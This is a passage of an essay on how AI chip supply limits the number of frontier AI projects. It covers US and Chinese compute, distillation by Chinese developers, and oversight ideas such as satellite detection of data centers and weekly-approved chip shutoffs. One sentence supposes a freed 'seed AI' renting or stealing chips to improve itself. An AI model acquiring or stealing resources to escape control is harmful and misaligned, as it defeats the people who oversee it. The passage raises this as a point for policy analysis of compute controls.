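All these proposals assume that people can choose how many projects there are, but for the most advanced AIs, the supply of chips may largely determine the number. In November 2026, Epoch AI compared Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, with Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the Chinese site's capacity at about 81,000 H100-equivalents. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that this is only 7% of the capacity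 of Colossus 2. China has enough electricity but too few good chips, and Epoch does not expect the gap to close this decade.

Ownership is concentrated in America as well. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that China has access to 4.6 million H100-equivalents, about a million of them through foreign cloud services. If a leading project needs a million, somewhat less than OpenAI has, all of China's computing power would be enough for four such projects, but not for Goertzel's hundreds of independent AIs at that scale.

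Yet scarce chips have held back imitators much less than the gap in hardware would suggest. According to Epoch AI, the largest AI data center had about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, and the record has doubled every seven months since. China's Horinger data center reached 80,000 two years later, in August 2026. But the Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind American ones, even though the United States has roughly sixteen times as much computing power for training.

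The lag is small partly because followers need less computing power than leaders. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released in January 2026, with about a tenth of the computing power OpenAI used for GPT-5, and Kimi scored only 2 points lower. (The estimate of GPT-5's computing power is speculative.) Renting computing power abroad also helps Chinese companies. The Institute for Progress attributes much of the small lag to distillation, and the House chairmen say that federal investigators caught major Chinese developers using fake accounts to collect the outputs of American models. China has rejected accusations of malicious distillation. If copying is the main reason the lag is small, open models will stay close behind closed models but have trouble overtaking them, and they may inherit the closed models' flaws.

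Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training one. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best AIs from a year or less earlier. Scarce chips therefore limit the number of new designs much more than the number of owners, which strengthens the pattern of many copies and few independent attempts. Scarcity would also slow a seed AI that someone downloads and sets free, since it would need many chips to improve itself quickly. It might have to rent or steal them, which would give people a chance to notice.

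Large data centers are also hard to hide. Epoch based its estimate for Horinger on the number and size of the cooling units in satellite images, then checked the result against the site's substation and backup generators. Governments that agreed to allow only a few supervised projects could watch for others in the same way. In 2025 Buterin suggested a stronger measure for emergencies, in which industrial AI chips would stop working unless several international bodies approved them every week. Governments could then cut the world's available computing power by 90% or more for a year or two.

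Such controls would weaken as training became more efficient. Suppose that building an AI of a given ability takes a million H100-equivalents today and that this requirement falls by two-thirds each year. A site the size of Horinger would have enough computing power to build it after about 2.3 years, and a site with 1,000 H100s after a little over six. Supervisors would have to track many more and much smaller sites, or accept that they could no longer control the number of projects.
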